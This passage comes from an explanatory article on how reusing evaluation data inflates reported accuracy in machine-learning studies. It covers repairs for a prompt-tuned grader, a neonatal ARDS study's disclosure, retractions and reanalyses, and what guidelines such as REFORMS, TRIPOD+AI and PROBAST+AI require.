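Pooling the old answers with the new ones would narrow the interval, but the pooled accuracy on 600 answers would still be about 1.8 points too high on average, because a third of the answers would carry the original bias. The old answers are better used as calibration data for the next version, which will then need its own test set.

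If the original paper also claimed that the chosen setting beats a simpler one, the developer has to score both on the new answers. Rescoring only the chosen setting would mean comparing scores from different sets of answers.

### Rerunning the procedure

Nested resampling needs no new labels. If the developer wrote the 20 settings before reading any of the 200 answers and stored the grader's marks, the calculation takes seconds. It changes the reported accuracy but not the grader, because the last step of the nested procedure picks the setting with the best score on all 200 answers, which is the published one. The interval will be at least ±5.5 points wide, since there are still only 200 answers.

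This repair fails if the developer wrote the settings after reading all 200 answers, because every fold then contains answers that shaped the prompts.

The repair also requires code that still runs. *REFORMS* describes how Liu and Salganik tried to reproduce the results of 12 papers in a journal issue they edited, all predicting children's life outcomes from one shared dataset. After 13 months, with the authors' help, they had succeeded for 7 of the papers. Outsiders often cannot get the data. Gabelica and colleagues, whose study *REFORMS* also describes, followed up 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, and received no data for 1,669 of them. In most cases, then, only the original authors can make this repair.

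### Subtracting the optimism

An author can also estimate how much the overlap inflated the score and deduct it. For the grader, the best-of-20 formula gives a deduction of 5.3 points if the settings' scores are independent, which leaves 80.0%. If two typical settings mark only 16% of the answers differently, the deduction is 3.7 points, which leaves 81.6%. Rerunning the selection on shuffled labels gives a deduction without assuming how correlated the settings' scores are.

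Both deductions cover the worst case for the choice among the 20 settings, but not anything the developer learned from reading the answers. The result is a plausible range for someone deciding whether to continue a project or reading an old paper. It shouldn't be reported as a new headline figure with a narrow interval.

The bootstrap is the usual way to correct for optimism in a fitted model's reported accuracy. If the correction covers only the final fit, the reported accuracy still includes the optimism from choosing the features and the algorithm.

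### Withdrawing the claim, and what to write

Sometimes none of this is possible, for example because the developer tuned the prompt by hand, lost the earlier versions and has no money for new labels. The developer should then withdraw the 85.3% as a claim about new answers. Kapoor and Narayanan put the burden of proof on the researcher who makes the claim, so a developer who cannot show that the overlap was harmless should not leave readers to assume that it was. The prompt, the labelled answers and an analysis of typical mistakes may still be worth publishing.

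A developer who has tested on new answers could put this sentence in the abstract:

> After making our final choice of setting, we tested the grader once on 400 new answers, and it was 79.0% accurate (95% interval 75% to 83%). This replaces our earlier figure of 85.3%, which came from the same 200 answers we had used to choose among 20 settings.

The sentence gives readers the new figure and its uncertainty, and enough about the old one to see why it was wrong. Without new answers, the developer could write:

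> The grader scored 85.3% on the 200 answers we used to choose among 20 settings, so this is an apparent accuracy. We make no claim about the grader's accuracy on new answers.

Readers need to know which data the researchers used twice, for what purposes, and how many versions of the system they compared. A general remark under "limitations", such as "some overfitting is possible", is much less useful because it would be true of almost any study.

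### A disclosure worth copying

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *A predictive model based on maternal immune-inflammatory markers for ARDS identification*, disclose an overlap in this kind of detail. They studied newborns on ventilators and tried to tell acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury, from other causes of breathing trouble, using information about the mother from before the birth. They had 227 mother–infant pairs from two hospitals and split them at random into a training part of 158 and a test part of 69, of whom 33 had the syndrome. Their final model is a random forest with six predictors. The abstract reports three AUC values for it:

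| AUC | How the team calculated it | Why it is not fully clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.729 | Five-fold cross-validation in the training part, repeated 20 times | The team had already used the whole training part to choose the predictors |
| 0.793 | Apparent AUC of 0.889 in the training part, minus a bootstrap estimate of optimism of 0.096 | The bootstrap repeated only the final fit, not the choice of predictors and algorithm |
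| 0.827 | One run on the test part | The team had already used the test part to evaluate an earlier model with eight predictors |

The team reports 0.729, the lowest of the three figures, as its principal estimate and the other two as secondary. It acknowledges that even 0.729 may be too high, because a fully nested analysis would have chosen the predictors again in every fold. It also does not offer a convenient explanation for the order of the three figures. The 95% interval for the test part, 0.712 to 0.923, includes the other two values, so chance alone could explain the differences.

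The 0.729 also contains some selection bias, because it is the highest of 24 cross-validated scores from four sets of predictors and six algorithms. The team does not list this as a weakness. The bias is probably small, because the other three predictor sets gave similar scores with a random forest (0.697 to 0.718).

The bootstrap figure is 0.064 above the cross-validated one, and the choice of predictors cannot explain the gap because both calculations used the same six. Cross-validation trained each model on about 126 newborns instead of 158, which lowers its figure a little. The bootstrap also tends to correct too little for overfitting in random forests, as it probably did in Coley and colleagues' suicide predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore had good reason to prefer the lower figure.

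The team's disclosure omits how many versions it had scored on the test part. The team cut the earlier eight predictors to six by dropping two blood counts that a third index already included. It reports that test results played no part in the final selection, but readers cannot verify this.

The team might have been able to make stronger repairs. A program had done most of the choosing, so they could have added the rule about redundant blood counts to the code and repeated everything inside each fold. They might also have tested on new cases. The hospitals had supplied 227 pairs in 19 months, or about 12 a month, and the paper appeared nine months after enrolment ended. At that rate there would have been about 100 new pairs by then, more than in the original test part, although specialists would have had to diagnose each one.

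Zhang and colleagues also gave up a claim that their data did not support, concluding that the random forest was no better than logistic regression at telling the two groups apart. With the same six predictors, the regression had an AUC of 0.838 in the test part, compared with 0.827 for the random forest, and 0.706 in cross-validation, compared with 0.729. The team published the regression's coefficients so that others can test it.

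### Corrections by other researchers

Often somebody else finds the error after the result has spread. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a newsletter post by members of the REFORMS group, describes a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy and was covered by *Scientific American* and Axios. The newsletter's writers found that the researchers had evaluated the model on its training data or on very similar data. The post doesn't give a corrected figure to replace the 97%.

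The post also mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had collected more than 600 citations before other researchers discovered leakage in it. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024. A retraction withdraws a false claim but doesn't usually supply a corrected one.

Reanalyses are more informative. Ambroise and McLachlan's reanalysis of the colon cancer data replaced the published error rate of 6.5% with one of about 15%. A corrected score should appear everywhere the old one did, including the abstract. In the breast cancer study that Simon described, it appeared only in an online supplement.

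### What reporting rules require

Several guidelines cover the information a reader needs to spot overlap. *REFORMS* (*Science Advances*, May 2024) is a 32-item checklist for any science that uses machine learning. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 items for papers on clinical prediction models. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for journal reviewers, regulators and others who judge such models. The table lists the items that bear on overlap.

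| Rules | What the author reports or the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| REFORMS, items 5c to 5e | How the authors split the data, selected the model and tuned it |
| REFORMS, items 6a and 6b | Why no test information reached preprocessing or modelling, and how the authors dealt with duplicates and related cases |
| TRIPOD+AI, items 12a and 12c | How the authors used the data, and every step of model building, including tuning |
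| TRIPOD+AI, items 15 and 21 | How the authors found any thresholds, and the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis, including tuning |
| PROBAST+AI, evaluation question 4.1 | Whether the authors went beyond apparent performance |
| PROBAST+AI, evaluation questions 4.5 and 4.6 | Whether there is evidence that they avoided leakage after a split, and whether any resampling repeated all the development steps |

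An author can follow TRIPOD+AI completely and still publish an inflated figure, because the guideline covers only what to report. Collins and colleagues warn that it is not a tool for judging quality and refer readers to PROBAST for that. In the neonatal study, Zhang and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and described their overlap clearly, but disclosing the bias did not remove it. An assessor using PROBAST+AI would still have to answer "no" to question 4.6, because the resampling did not repeat the choice of predictors.

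No TRIPOD+AI item explicitly covers how many versions the authors scored on the test data or who had seen the test results. REFORMS comes closer, since its item 5a is a detailed description of all models trained. Authors should report both facts even when no rule requires them.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, a web page with the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and for tuning the settings it does not learn in training. Testing data are for "an independent evaluation" that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service. Under these definitions, the developer's 85.3% would be a result on validation data, and only the 79.0% would be a result on testing data. A medical reader who saw "85.3% on validation data" would probably assume that the data had not been used for tuning.

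The Act gives little meaning to the word "independent", which Article 3 does not define. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Nothing there limits how often a company may use the same testing data. The Act classifies exam marking as high-risk, but these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as exam marking, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

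### Whether checklists change practice

Some evidence suggests that checklists improve reporting. According to *REFORMS*, about half of the papers submitted in 2018 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. In 2019, the organizers introduced a checklist that recommended sharing code and data but did not require it, and the proportion rose to over 75%. There was no comparison group, so part of the rise may have happened anyway. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the NeurIPS programme, also cites a 2012 review which found that CONSORT, a checklist for randomized trials, had made reporting more complete. Neither result shows that authors made fewer errors.

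Reporting of prediction models in medicine has been less encouraging. A 2021 review, *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, concluded that reporting in cancer research still needed to improve, six years after the first TRIPOD checklist. A 2026 review, *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, used the older version of PROBAST. Many of the studies it covered did not report tuning, thresholds or protection against leakage, so the newer version's added questions would mostly have measured missing information instead of bias.

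Nobody can yet say whether TRIPOD+AI has done better. A tool for scoring how closely papers follow it, *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025), came out only in December 2025. The tool breaks the guideline into 136 elements, which should allow comparisons between fields.

A completed checklist is also of little use if nobody can check the answers. *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, a study of predictions from brain scans, points out that researchers often have to apply for access to such data, so reviewers may be unable to verify the answers on a form. It advises researchers who get a surprisingly good result to have a colleague read the code or to repeat the analysis on synthetic data.
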